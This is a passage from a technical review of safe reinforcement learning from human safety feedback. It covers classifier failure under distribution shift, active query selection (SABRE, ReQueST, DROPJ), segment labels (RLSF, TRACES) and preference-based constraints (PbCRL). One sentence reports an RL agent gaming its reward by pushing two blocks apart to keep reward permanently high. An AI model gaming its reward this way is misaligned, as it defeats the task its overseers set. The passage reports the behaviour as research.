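A classifier can also fail because the agent's surroundings change, even if the agent does nothing to exploit the classifier. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested classifiers that predict whether a robot's action will lead to an unsafe event, then changed the scene, for example by adding unfamiliar objects or rearranging cables. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe runs caught and the share of safe runs passed. Guessing scores 0.5.

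| Task | Standard classifier: familiar | Changed | SEVI: familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a block from a stack | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Fit a nut onto a peg | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Insert a USB connector | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

SEVI's classifier also estimates how much evidence supports each prediction. If the predicted risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over. When a physical robot was learning to insert the USB connector, three hours of training produced an average of 56 unsafe events with no safety filter, 32 when SEVI used only the predicted risk, and 15 when it also used the uncertainty. However, in changed conditions, the classifier still missed 43 percent of the unsafe USB runs, and Shithil and Liu do not claim that the system can prevent every violation.

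Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe is a sensible response to distribution shift. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) applies this rule to robots that predict the future with a learned model. The rule requires a safe recovery action, and it fails when the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence.

The training data can make such errors more likely. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes classifiers that learn mainly from the actions of a cautious safety policy. A policy optimized only for safety may never pick up a bag or drag it across a table, so the classifier is trained on few examples of the actions it will later have to judge. Performance also depends on whether the classifier takes the action as input. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable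 Action Shields* (2026), a classifier that judged state-action pairs coped better with changed conditions than one that judged only states and relied on a fixed model to predict where each action would lead. With heavy random noise in the actions, the state-only classifier did better.

Changes in conditions also affect the agent's own training. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to recommend insulin and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met the safety limits for the training patients often violated them for new ones. The researchers added a filter that predicts each patient's blood sugar from that patient's recent data and discourages risky recommendations. For strong algorithms, it increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13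 to 14 percent. To allow for prediction errors, the filter treats a predicted level below 80 milligrams per decilitre as too low, although the clinical limit is 70.

Current robot systems still keep a person as a backup. In *PAKT* (2026), a learned classifier decides whether the robot has succeeded, but an operator supervises and can take over whenever the behaviour looks unsafe. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand control back, and a human can still take over as a last resort.

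## Choosing which state-action pairs to ask about

Suppose a million states lie in a row, and an action is safe up to some point and unsafe beyond it. A label on the middle state halves the range in which the boundary can lie. Each further label at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again, so about 20 labels are enough to locate the boundary, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 0.8 seconds per label, that takes 16 seconds. If the safe and unsafe states could form any pattern, a person would have to label all one million states, which would take more than nine days without a break.

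The saving depends on both the simple rule and the choice of questions. Labeling 1,000 randomly chosen states would typically still leave the boundary somewhere in a gap of about 2,000 unlabeled states.

In active learning, an algorithm picks the examples that people label. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this by having the agent request feedback, after each episode, only on the state-action pairs it is most uncertain about. With yes-or-no labels, the usual measures of uncertainty are all highest for the pairs whose predicted probability of being safe is closest to 50 percent. Choosing by uncertainty helps the agent select among pairs it has already met, but the agent also has to decide where to go to find pairs worth asking about.

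### Why the agent can't jump to the middle

The million states could be positions in a very long corridor with a staircase somewhere along it. A robot starts at the safe end, and the action in question is rolling forward one position. Under Bennett and colleagues' rules, the robot may never take an unsafe action and may ask only about states it has already observed.

The robot can't ask about the middle of the corridor until it has been there, and it can't go there until the person has labeled every step on the way safe. It has to ask about the first position, roll forward, observe the second position and ask again. If the boundary is in the middle, this takes 500,000 labels instead of 20. The person answers only between episodes, so each label also takes an episode.

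The search becomes much faster if the robot can observe many states safely. If someone set it down at a random position each morning, it would soon have pictures from all over the corridor and could run a binary search over them.

In a simple strategy, the robot pursues its task until it reaches a state where the safe actions are unknown, switches to behaviour known to be safe, and asks about that state afterwards. Bennett and colleagues see two problems with this. Nothing directs the robot towards the states that would be most informative about safety, so nobody can say how fast its uncertainty will shrink. The robot's policy may also change after every episode, which makes it hard to limit the number of questions.

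### How SABRE works

SABRE (Safe Binary-feedback Reinforcement Learning) treats the search for useful questions as a separate reinforcement learning task. It starts with a class of candidate safety functions, each of which labels every state-action pair safe or unsafe. The candidates that agree with all the labels collected so far form the version space. An action's region of disagreement is the set of states where these candidates differ on whether the action is safe.

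The algorithm also needs one policy that is certainly safe, such as staying put. It then works as follows:

1. It permits the safe policy and every policy that takes only actions that all remaining candidates call safe.
2. It sets the task reward aside and gives a reward of 1 for each visit to a state where the candidates disagree about some action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the permitted policy that collects the most of this reward.
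3. The agent runs that policy for a batch of episodes and records the states it observes.
4. Between episodes, a person labels the disputed actions in those states, and the algorithm discards every candidate that contradicts an answer. Steps 2 to 4 repeat several times.
5. The algorithm returns to step 1, where the new labels permit more policies.
6. After a fixed number of these rounds, it restores the task reward and learns the best permitted policy.

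In the earlier threshold rule example, rolling forward is labelled safe at 1.5 metres from the stairs and unsafe at 0.3 metres. If each roll covers half a metre, the robot is allowed to roll from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, where it collects the exploration reward but may not roll any further. After the episode, its owner labels rolling forward at 1 metre safe. That label also settles every position between 1 and 1.5 metres, so the owner needn't label them. In the next round, the robot may roll on to 0.5 metres.

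Each round can extend the safe routes by a step, so the algorithm uses as many rounds as there are steps in an episode. To enforce the limits, a software layer can replace any action that the labels haven't yet proved safe with the safe policy's action. A blocker like the one Saunders and colleagues trained instead allows any action that it doesn't predict to be dangerous.

The exploration reward also serves the task. Let U be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting a disputed state during an episode. If the agent earns at most 1 per step and an episode has H steps, the final policy falls short of the best safe policy by at most

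(its shortfall among the permitted policies) + H × U.

With 5 steps and a U of 1 percent, the agent loses at most 0.05 points per episode because of the remaining uncertainty. The agent can therefore leave a region unlabelled if no safe policy is likely to go there.

### What the guarantee requires

Bennett and colleagues prove that, with certainty, SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training and its final policy is safe, provided that the true safety function is among the candidates and the known safe policy really is safe.

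The labels must also be correct. SABRE discards every candidate safety function that contradicts a label, so one wrong label permanently eliminates the true one. The algorithm may then permit unsafe actions. Mistakes in late or difficult judgements are therefore more serious here than in a neural network's training data, where a few wrong labels may have little effect.

Performance requires three more conditions. The reinforcement learning algorithm must be able to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward while using only permitted policies. A limited number of policies must be enough to cover the environment, and each label must tend to remove a good part of the disagreement.

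### How many labels SABRE needs

Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most

A × H² × d_Π × d_θ² × d_VC × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ).

The number of episodes is at most

H⁴ × d_Π × d_θ² × d_VC × (1/ε) × log(1/δ) + H × d_Π × n(ε/H², δ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is the number of actions, and H is the number of steps in an episode.
- ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy, and δ is the acceptable probability of missing that target.
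- d_VC is the VC dimension of the class of candidates.
- d_Π, the policy-cover dimension, is the number of policies needed so that their visits to any set of states add up to at least those of any single safe policy.
- d_θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how much disagreement remains among candidates that are nearly right.
- n(ε/H², δ) is the number of episodes that the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm needs to come within ε/H² of the best reward.

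The disagreement coefficient compares the share of states on which the remaining candidate classifiers can disagree with the share that each can get wrong. Suppose a threshold separates safe from unsafe positions on a line, the agent visits all positions equally often, and each remaining candidate misclassifies at most 1 percent of them. The candidate thresholds then lie within 1 percent of the line's length on either side of the true one, so they disagree on at most 2 percent of positions and the coefficient is 2. If instead any pattern of labels is possible on 1,000 equally common states, a candidate can be wrong about any single state. Candidates that are each wrong on 0.1 percent of states can then disagree about all the states, so the coefficient is 1,000.

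Greater precision requires a much larger increase in episodes than in labels. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the first part of the episode bound by 100 but the label bound by only 3. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies that first part by 16 and the label bound by 4. The agent may need many more episodes to find the last disputed states, but the person doesn't have to label anything in episodes without disputed states.

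However, the label bound can still grow with the number of states. In an MDP with S states and no further structure, Bennett and colleagues can guarantee only that d_Π is at most S. If S doubles, so does the label bound, even when the safety rule is as simple as a threshold. Some growth is unavoidable in the corridor, because the robot can't take advantage of the simple rule when it has to walk to each state where a label would be useful. If the safety rule is also arbitrary, d_VC and d_θ grow too, and the bound exceeds the S × A entries of the full table.

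Camera images need not make this worse. In a block MDP, each image comes from one of S hidden situations, and no two situations can produce the same image. The bound then depends on the number of situations, not the number of possible images, so changing a room's curtains doesn't increase S. But the agent has to learn which images come from the same situation. The episode bound for the algorithm that Bennett and colleagues use as an example grows with S⁹, so doubling the number of situations multiplies it by 512.

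### The experiment with SABRE

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small block MDP with 4 actions, 5 steps per episode and 21 hidden states. The paths included one with high rewards where the agent learned little about safety, one with low rewards where it learned about safety quickly, an unsafe one, and a safe one with no reward. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to find the policies.

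Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions. It first explored the low-reward path, then switched to a policy that did about as well as one trained by PPO alone. PPO took many unsafe actions during training. SABRE requested labels for about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs it encountered. That is about 70 labels counting only the actions taken, or 280 counting all four actions in every observed state. A person could give 280 labels in under four minutes.

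The test shows that the algorithm can work, but the test case was easy. The agent received a list of safety features for every action, and the true rule was a linear function of them, as SABRE assumes. A program supplied perfect labels. The researchers had also designed the environment so that exploring for safety first would help. PPO lacks the guarantee that the theory requires, although it did well enough here.

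*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a theoretical result for agents that must learn both the task and what is safe from yes-or-no judgements. It requires every policy the agent runs during training to satisfy the safety constraints. The number of trajectories its method needs matches, in the leading terms, what safe exploration needs with numeric reward and safety signals. But the constraints limit only expected costs, so a policy may still take some unsafe actions, which SABRE's guarantee rules out.

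### Asking about imagined behaviour

The corridor problem disappears if the agent can show a person states it has never visited. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called ReQueST that does this. The agent first learns a model of its environment from recorded behaviour. ReQueST then uses the model to generate short imagined trajectories, and a person labels each transition good, unsafe or neutral. Several classifiers learn from the labels, and their average prediction determines the agent's reward.

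ReQueST generates four kinds of trajectories:

- those on which the classifiers disagree most, because the labels will probably change the predictions;
- those with the highest predicted reward, to expose bad behaviour that the classifiers overrate;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- those least like the trajectories already labelled.

The low-reward trajectories address the rarity of catastrophic examples, which is the main source of human labeling time in Saunders and colleagues' formula. Because the trajectories are imagined, they can show a car driving off the road as often as training the classifiers requires. In a car-racing game, leaving out questions about these trajectories hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind of question.

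To generate a question, ReQueST looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the trajectory is by one of the four criteria and p is its probability under the learned model. A small λ allows strange but informative questions, while a large one keeps them realistic.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task in which the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The agent started in the corner far from the trap in training, but next to the trap in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods that used labels only on real behaviour learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

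At first the classifiers predicted high rewards beyond the goal, so ReQueST queried the simulated user about that area, and the user's answers corrected the mistake. Later, ReQueST's queries about uncertain cases were concentrated along the edges of the goal and the trap, much as the search in the row of a million states closes in on the boundary.

But this experiment provides little evidence about learned models, because the researchers wrote the model by hand and set λ to 0, so the method could in effect request labels for any point on the map. The method also had no advantage when the agent started from the same place in training and testing. The car-racing game was a better test because it used a learned model and images as states. There, ReQueST beat the comparison methods even when the starting conditions didn't change, and it worked best when the imagined trajectories had to follow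 the model exactly.

### Trials with people in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a more complex environment. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 8 hours each exploring the arena, with instructions not to fall off. Their 15,000 recordings trained the model. Contractors then gave feedback on imagined clips in two further jobs, of 8 and 2 hours. Instead of picking labels, they drew a curve under each clip to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, and dropped it to the minimum near the edge. The first 500 curves covered clips with random actions, and the next 200 covered clips with especially high or low predicted rewards.

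The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. Training it with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent, depending on the size of the arena, and all of those falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. When the researchers removed the recordings of the contractors' falls and repeated the whole process, the final agent was about as safe as before.

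In a second version, the agent had to avoid two blocks whose distance from each other determined its reward. The standard agent pushed them apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, because its reward came from the contractors' judgements.

Asking about imagined situations kept the feedback down to 10 hours, but the whole process took 170. About 94 percent of the human work was exploration, which replaced judging as the most time-consuming part. The model learned from that exploration can be reused for other tasks in the same place. Exploration also requires people who can do it safely, and Rahtz and colleagues mention helicopter flight as a task where few could.

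With the three simple labels from the original method, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the classifier had almost no examples of success. The curves gave feedback on every frame, including how close the agent was to an apple. Simple labels may be enough to mark danger, but they can work poorly for teaching a task in which success is rare.

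### Letting the person drive in the model

ReQueST's search for good questions is slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, it took over three minutes to generate a single 50-step clip. The paper's method, DROPJ, instead lets a person drive a car inside the learned model and visit dangerous places on purpose. Ten of these runs, each about 30 seconds long, supply all the clips.

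The person then sees pairs of clips and says whether each is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically. If both are safe, the person chooses the better one. The system converts the answer into a target probability μ that the first clip is better:

- 1 or 0 if only one clip is safe;
- 0.75 or 0.25 if both are safe and the person prefers one;
- 0.5 if both are unsafe or equally good.

This favours safety because of how the preference model works. The model sets the probability that the first clip is preferred at 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first clip's total predicted reward minus the second's. A target probability of 0.75 fits best when Δ is about 1.1. With a target of 1, a larger Δ always fits better, so training keeps pushing the predicted rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

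The table shows how much human time went into each method's best agent in a car-racing game, where driving on the grass or kerb counted as unsafe.

| Method | Making the clips | Answers | Time per answer | Total answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 242 minutes of waiting | 3,675 | 1.7 seconds | 102 minutes |
| Simple labels on the person's own runs | 5 minutes of driving | 2,205 | 1.7 seconds | 61 minutes |
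| DROPJ | 5 minutes of driving | 500 | 7.9 seconds | 66 minutes |

DROPJ's agent spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on simple labels or on preferences without the safety questions. It slowed down for bends and did not drive as far as the best preference-only agent. An agent trained on a second person's answers stayed off the grass in all ten test runs. A standard agent drove about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

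These figures leave out the 600 recorded runs that trained the model, some of which included deliberately unsafe driving. Unsafe driving is harmless in a game, but with a real car, somebody would have to stage such examples safely or use records of past accidents.

With DROPJ, the agent rarely left the road even when the researchers corrupted 60 percent of the answers about which of two safe clips was better. Errors about safety were much more damaging, and performance collapsed when more than about 15 percent of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. The two people disagreed on only about 2 percent of pairs with an unsafe clip, but that figure excludes pairs that either of them skipped.

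### When the model is wrong

An error in the learned model can lead the person to label something that would never happen, and the agent may later use the same faulty predictions to plan its actions. In the experiments by Rahtz and colleagues, apples flickered in and out of the predicted clips, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. If the first frame didn't show the dangerous blocks, the model generated blocks in arbitrary places. The contractors had to give a neutral rating whenever a clip became too blurry to judge.

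Some clips are better left unlabelled. In DROPJ's driving task, both labellers skipped 172 of 600 pairs, partly because the model had produced impossible scenes and partly because the right label was unclear. Skipping avoids false labels, but it can leave gaps in the situations that the model predicts badly.

A poor model doesn't always ruin the result. With 25 recordings instead of 600, DROPJ's model could barely reproduce bends, but its agent still drove fairly well and mostly stayed off the grass. The agent could no longer plan with only 10 recordings. The agent also coped when either the road or the grass changed colour, but did much worse when both changed at once.

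A danger missing from the recordings is harder to deal with. If no recording contains an ambulance, the model has no basis for generating one, so nobody will be asked about it. Asking about generated situations can therefore reduce the number of labels, but the recordings still have to cover the environment.

Rahtz and colleagues consider it possible in principle to check the finished agent inside the model before letting it act for real, but their models didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough. So they chose some settings by testing agents in the real environment, which would risk the harm the method is meant to avoid if a fall did real damage. They expected better video models to help.

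### Changing the form of the question

A yes-or-no label may not be the best kind of feedback to request in every state. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose both which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. They focus on side effects that the task reward doesn't account for, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The robot learns a penalty of 0 for an action without side effects, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one.

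Each form of feedback tells the robot something different:

| Format | What the person does | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | That action is acceptable or unacceptable |
| Correction | Steps in with a better action | All other actions in that state are unacceptable |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The other action is unacceptable |
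| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The robot's own choice is unacceptable if it differs |
| Gaze | Looks at part of the scene | Actions that lead elsewhere are unacceptable |

Approvals and corrections also have versions in which the person says how severe the side effect is. The robot can mark safe actions unacceptable. If a person corrects a vacuum by turning it left, the robot marks turning right unacceptable, even though it may have been just as safe. The robot also marks one of the two actions in a ranking unacceptable when both are safe.

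The method first groups states with similar features. In the vase task, these are states without a vase, with a vase on carpet and with a vase on a hard floor. In each round, the robot picks at least one state from every group, and more from groups where the latest answers contradicted its predictions. It then picks the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f)/(V_f × C(f)) + √(log t/(n_f + ε)).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, and C(f) is the effort that answering takes. V_f is the gap that remained between the person's answers and the robot's predictions after the robot last learned from that format. The second term favours formats the robot has rarely used. In it, t is the round number, n_f is the number of times the robot has received that format, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The robot uses one format for a whole round,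 but the chosen states change from round to round, so different regions can get different kinds of feedback.

In four simulated tasks, the robot's side effects were similar to or lower than those with the other ways of choosing questions. The table shows the average cost of completing each task, where lower is better.

| Robot | City navigation | Room with vases | Pushing a box | Crossing a road |
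|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 61,661 |
| Knows all penalties in advance | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 3,760 |
| Chooses its questions | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 1,727 |

Avoiding damage made the first three tasks take longer, by 75 percent in the room with vases. In the road-crossing game, avoiding cars also saved a lot of time, because a collision sends the player back.

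Anand and Saisubramanian also tested formats on their own. Approval, which is the same as a safety label on a single action, took more answers than corrections did to reduce side effects. Adding corrections to approvals helped considerably. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box-pushing task, but after them in the room with vases. The best order would be hard to know in advance, which is a good reason to let the robot adapt.

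The savings rely on a small set of features that determine which actions cause damage. The vase task has three kinds of state, so the robot has little to learn however large the room is. A program supplied most of the answers. The method also assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate and that the robot already knows which formats a person prefers. Anand and Saisubramanian plan to test these assumptions with real users. Corrections may look less attractive in those tests, because they require someone to watch the robot and step in at the right moment.

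## Labelling stretches of behaviour instead of single actions

A system can also save human labour by letting each label cover more than one action. Suppose the robot vacuum's owner watches a recording of a 1,000-step run. Labelling every step takes about 13 minutes at 0.8 seconds each, while judging the whole run takes one button press at the end.

If a segment counts as unsafe when any of its steps is unsafe, a "safe" label gives much more information than an "unsafe" one. For a ten-step segment, "safe" means that all ten steps are safe, but "unsafe" rules out only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of safe and unsafe steps, the one in which every step is safe. The learner has to compare many segments to solve the credit assignment problem, which here means working out which steps were unsafe.

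### How RLSF learns from segments

Chirra and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The evaluator watches a whole run, then labels each segment of k steps, where k can range from one step to the full run. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues expect this rule to give more consistent labels than counting unsafe steps or relying on the evaluator's overall impression.

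Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that a state-action pair is safe. Since a segment is safe only if every step is, its probability of being safe is the product

P = p(s₁, a₁) × p(s₂, a₂) × … × p(s_k, a_k).

Training the classifier to make the observed labels as probable as possible fails when segments are long. This training raises log P for safe segments and log(1 − P) for unsafe ones. An untrained classifier might give every step a probability of 0.5, so for 500 steps P is about 10⁻¹⁵¹. The size of the correction from an unsafe label depends on P/(1 − P), which is then practically zero. If the classifier rates nearly every step as safe, P approaches 1 and the same expression becomes very large. When Chirra and colleagues tried this, the corrections quickly vanished or exploded.

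RLSF therefore replaces 1 − P with

(1 − p(s₁, a₁)) × (1 − p(s₂, a₂)) × … × (1 − p(s_k, a_k)).

This method gives every step the label of its segment, which turns training into ordinary classification. The new loss (the quantity that training reduces) is never smaller than the original, so reducing it also lowers the highest value the original can take. Many of the step labels are wrong, but every error is a safe step labelled "unsafe" because it appeared in an unsafe segment. The same safe step is labelled "safe" when it appears in a safe segment, so it gets a mixture of both labels.

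With this loss, the best estimate for each pair is

p(s, a) = d_g/(d_g + d_b),

where d_g is how often the pair occurs in segments labelled safe and d_b is how often it occurs in segments labelled unsafe. RLSF gives the pair a cost of 1 if p is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

### When a safe action gets the blame

Suppose the owner labels 100 complete runs of the vacuum, and 40 are unsafe because the robot rolled forward at the top of the stairs. The robot takes each action below at most once per run.

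| State and action | Safe runs | Unsafe runs | p | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the charging station | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Roll along the hallway | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | Unsafe |
| Roll forward at the top of the stairs | 0 | 40 | 0.00 | Unsafe |

Rolling along the hallway is harmless, but the robot mostly did this on its way to the stairs. If 60 of the 100 runs had been unsafe, even leaving the charging station would have been classified as unsafe, with p = 0.40.

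Shorter segments help by separating the hallway from the stairs. But if segments are longer than one step, a safe action that usually comes just before or after an unsafe one can still share the unsafe action's label. d_b is certain to be zero for every safe pair only when each segment is a single step.

More data helps if it includes enough safe trips through the hallway. Another 31 would raise p to 41/81, just over one half. But a robot that treats the hallway as unsafe avoids it and never makes those trips. Chirra and colleagues suspect this loop made the policy too cautious in one of their tests, in which they kept only the labels from about the last two rounds of data collection. Mistaking a dangerous place for a safe one tends to correct itself, because the robot goes there and the evaluator labels the danger, though possibly after an accident.

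Wrongly blamed actions make the agent less useful but not less safe. A policy's learned cost exceeds its true cost by the expected number of times the agent takes such actions. Any policy that meets the limit on learned cost therefore also meets it on true cost, provided that the labels are correct and cover every pair. But the limit can also rule out acceptable policies. If the true cost is 30 and the agent takes 15 wrongly blamed actions, the learned cost is 45, which exceeds a limit of 40. Raising the limit can compensate for this and improved the return in one task, but nobody knows in advance how far it can safely be raised.

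### Showing only unfamiliar runs

To reduce the number of runs that the evaluator has to watch, RLSF uses novelty-based sampling:

1. It multiplies each state's measurements by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. This gives a short code that similar states usually share.
2. It counts how often each code has occurred in the runs labelled so far.
3. It calls a state novel if its code has never occurred, and a run novel if it contains at least a set number of novel states.
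4. It shows the evaluator every novel run and no others.

The method doesn't require setting the number of questions in advance, because novel runs become rarer as the agent's behaviour settles. It also needs only one classifier, while queries based on disagreement need several.

In one comparison, novelty-based sampling outperformed every alternative and used labels for slightly fewer runs, about 1,950 instead of 2,000. The alternatives selected either random runs or those with the most uncertain predictions, and requested labels either evenly over time or mostly at the start. Among these alternatives, selecting uncertain runs worked better than selecting at random, and requesting most labels early worked better than spreading the requests out.

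It can still miss dangers. Chirra and colleagues count only states, because counting state-action pairs gave worse results, so the evaluator may never see the agent do something new in familiar states. The signs also don't depend on the overall size of the measurements. If a state consisted only of a car's distance from a wall and its speed, 10 metres at 10 metres per second would have the same code as 30 metres at 30 metres per second. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 10 metres in the slower case, but in the faster one it needs 56 metres and has only 30.

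### What whole-run labels achieved

Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with a standard constrained algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true costs. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and increases the weight while the cost is over the limit. RLSF uses the same algorithm with its learned costs. In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF achieved about 80 percent or more of the return of the best run with known costs. The table shows selected results.

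| Task | Danger | One label covers | Return compared with known costs | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Moving too fast | Whole run | 94% | 0.05% of steps unsafe |
| Hopper | Moving too fast | Whole run | 83% | 0.29% of steps unsafe |
| Point Circle | Crossing a boundary | Whole run | 80% | 1.9% of steps unsafe |
| Car Circle | Crossing a boundary | Whole run | 65% | 0.54% of steps unsafe |
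| Point Goal | Hitting obstacles | Single step | 94% | Cost 35.1, limit 40 |
| Car Goal | Hitting obstacles | Single step | 89% | Cost 41.3, limit 40 |
| Point Push | Hitting obstacles | Single step | 45% | Cost 30.5, limit 35 |

In RLSF, whole-run labels worked for simple limits on speed or position. The Goal and Push tasks needed single-step labels because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. In Point Goal, longer segments made the learned cost much too high and sharply reduced performance. Three driving tasks also used single-step labels, because an untrained car drove so badly that nearly every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the classifier with almost no safe examples. RLSF therefore saved the least labelling in the tasks most like real traffic or a cluttered house.

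People still have to watch the recordings, even if they give fewer labels. The table below shows how long this would take at ten steps per second.

| Task | Runs shown | Labels | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 890 | 12 hours |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 4,170 | 116 hours |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 219 hours |
| Driving past a blocked road | 6,242 | 624,000 | 17 hours |

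An evaluator who labels whole runs gives far fewer labels but still has to watch each run for a single unsafe moment. In these experiments, a script with access to the true costs supplied all the labels.

A cost function learned from whole runs can also transfer to another robot body, as the one learned from single-step labels did. In the Circle task, the four-legged robot trained with the transferred cost function had a return of 2.00, and 0.18 percent of its steps were unsafe. One trained on the true costs had a return of 2.69, with 0.63 percent of its steps unsafe. To make the transfer possible, the researchers left each robot's own speed and acceleration out of the cost function's inputs, so it can't learn that an action is dangerous only at high speed.

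### Finding the step that made the difference

RLSF spreads the blame over a whole segment, whereas *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) estimates how much each step changed the chance that the run is safe. Its model predicts this chance after every step, and a step's score is the new prediction divided by the previous one. If the predictions for four steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.39, the scores are 0.98, 0.99, 0.41 and 0.98, so nearly all the blame falls on the third step.

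Multiplying the scores gives the prediction for the whole run, so the system can learn the scores from run-level labels. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping the expected sum of the log scores above log d. Low and Kumar set d to 0.9, which is meant to keep at least 90 percent of runs safe.

Unlike RLSF, this method doesn't need to know the cost limit, only whether a run, or part of one, stayed within it. The score can also depend on what happened earlier. If the owner tolerates three bumps against the furniture, the fourth can score much lower than the first. The method assumes that a run can never become safer again, which suits falls and collisions. Low and Kumar report results close to those of an algorithm that knows the true costs, but they also used a script to produce the labels.

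### Constraints from comparisons, and rare large costs

People can also compare two runs and say which was safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* combines such comparisons with safety labels on whole runs. Its method, PbCRL, uses the Bradley-Terry preference model, as DROPJ does, but with learned costs instead of rewards.

The model depends only on the difference between the two runs' costs, so PbCRL needs the safety labels to fix the limit. It treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit and sets that run's learned cost to 0. A run with learned cost C then has probability 1/(1 + e^C) of being labelled safe.

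Even so, a model that ranks every run correctly can badly underestimate the average cost. Suppose the limit is 20, eight runs each cost 10 and two each cost 80. The average is 24, so the policy breaks the limit. Suppose the model gives the low-cost runs a cost of −1 and the high-cost runs 3.5. Every run is on the correct side of 0, but the average is −0.1, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Safety problems often have a few runs with very large costs, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon afterwards.

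PbCRL corrects for this with a "dead zone". For a run labelled unsafe, training pushes the learned cost above a positive number δ instead of just above 0. If setting δ to 1 raises the two high-cost runs to 4.5, the average cost becomes 0.1 and the policy correctly counts as unsafe.

δ is hard to set because a yes-or-no label doesn't show whether a run slightly exceeded the limit or ended in a pile-up. PbCRL adjusts δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share, but this share doesn't reflect how badly those runs went wrong. In tests of different starting values of δ, 1 worked best and 2 made the agent too cautious.

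The table gives the average return, with the true cost in brackets.

| Task (limit) | Known costs | PbCRL | Bradley-Terry without a dead zone | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 (20.7) | 23.4 (18.5) | 24.3 (27.0) | 5.8 (8.2) |
| Push (35) | 4.8 (36.2) | 3.2 (34.9) | 4.1 (41.9) | 1.1 (20.1) |
| Button (40) | 9.0 (38.3) | 8.7 (37.5) | 9.0 (50.8) | −2.0 (4.3) |

Without the dead zone, agents earned more reward but exceeded the limit in every task. RLSF, trained here on labels for longer stretches of behaviour, was far too cautious. In the Goal task, its learned cost averaged 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2.

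PbCRL was tested under favourable conditions. Simulated evaluators answered 20,000 queries without mistakes. Of these, 18,000 were about recorded runs of an agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian, the comparison algorithm that used the known cost function. Such recordings might not exist in a real application without a cost function. The other 2,000 queries covered the new agent's own behaviour, and without them its cost in Goal was 22.7, above the limit.

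Only one test used human judgements. It involved a small language model trained on an existing dataset of people's preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Another language model judged the comparisons on harmlessness, and PbCRL won 82 percent of its comparisons, while the method without a dead zone won 77 percent.

### When people want different things

Comparisons are harder to interpret when people have different goals. Suppose most owners want their vacuum to clean the kitchen and a few prefer the bedroom, but none wants it to fall downstairs. If the system has no data on which owner wants which room, the owners' combined choices mix the shared safety rule with the majority's preference for the kitchen.

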